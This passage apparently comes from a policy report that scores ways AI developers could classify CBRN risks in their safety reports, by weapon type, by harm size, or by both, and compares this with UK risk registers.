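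**Comparing reports.** The type rule scores 2 because every company knows the four types, though a single label can misrepresent the danger. Chin, for instance, gives all CBRN risks one profile, in which harm follows a direct path and falls mainly on those directly involved. A contagious pathogen does not fit that profile, since most of its victims would never have been near the attack.

The size rule scores 1 because companies do not share a scale of harm. Even one company's figures may not be tied to particular risks. Stelling and colleagues found OpenAI's definition of severe harm vague and noted that the company does not apply it as a limit on any specific risk.

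The combined rule scores 2. A report that named both the weapon type and the grade would be more informative than one that named only the type, but companies would have to agree on the grades. Shared grades can work within one country. In the UK, Staffordshire Prepared gives its three sizes of CBRN attack the same numbers, 7 to 9, as the national register, so readers can compare the two directly. The government sets the scale, and panels of outside experts review the risks. AI developers have no equivalent body, so two companies could put the same dirty bomb in different grades.
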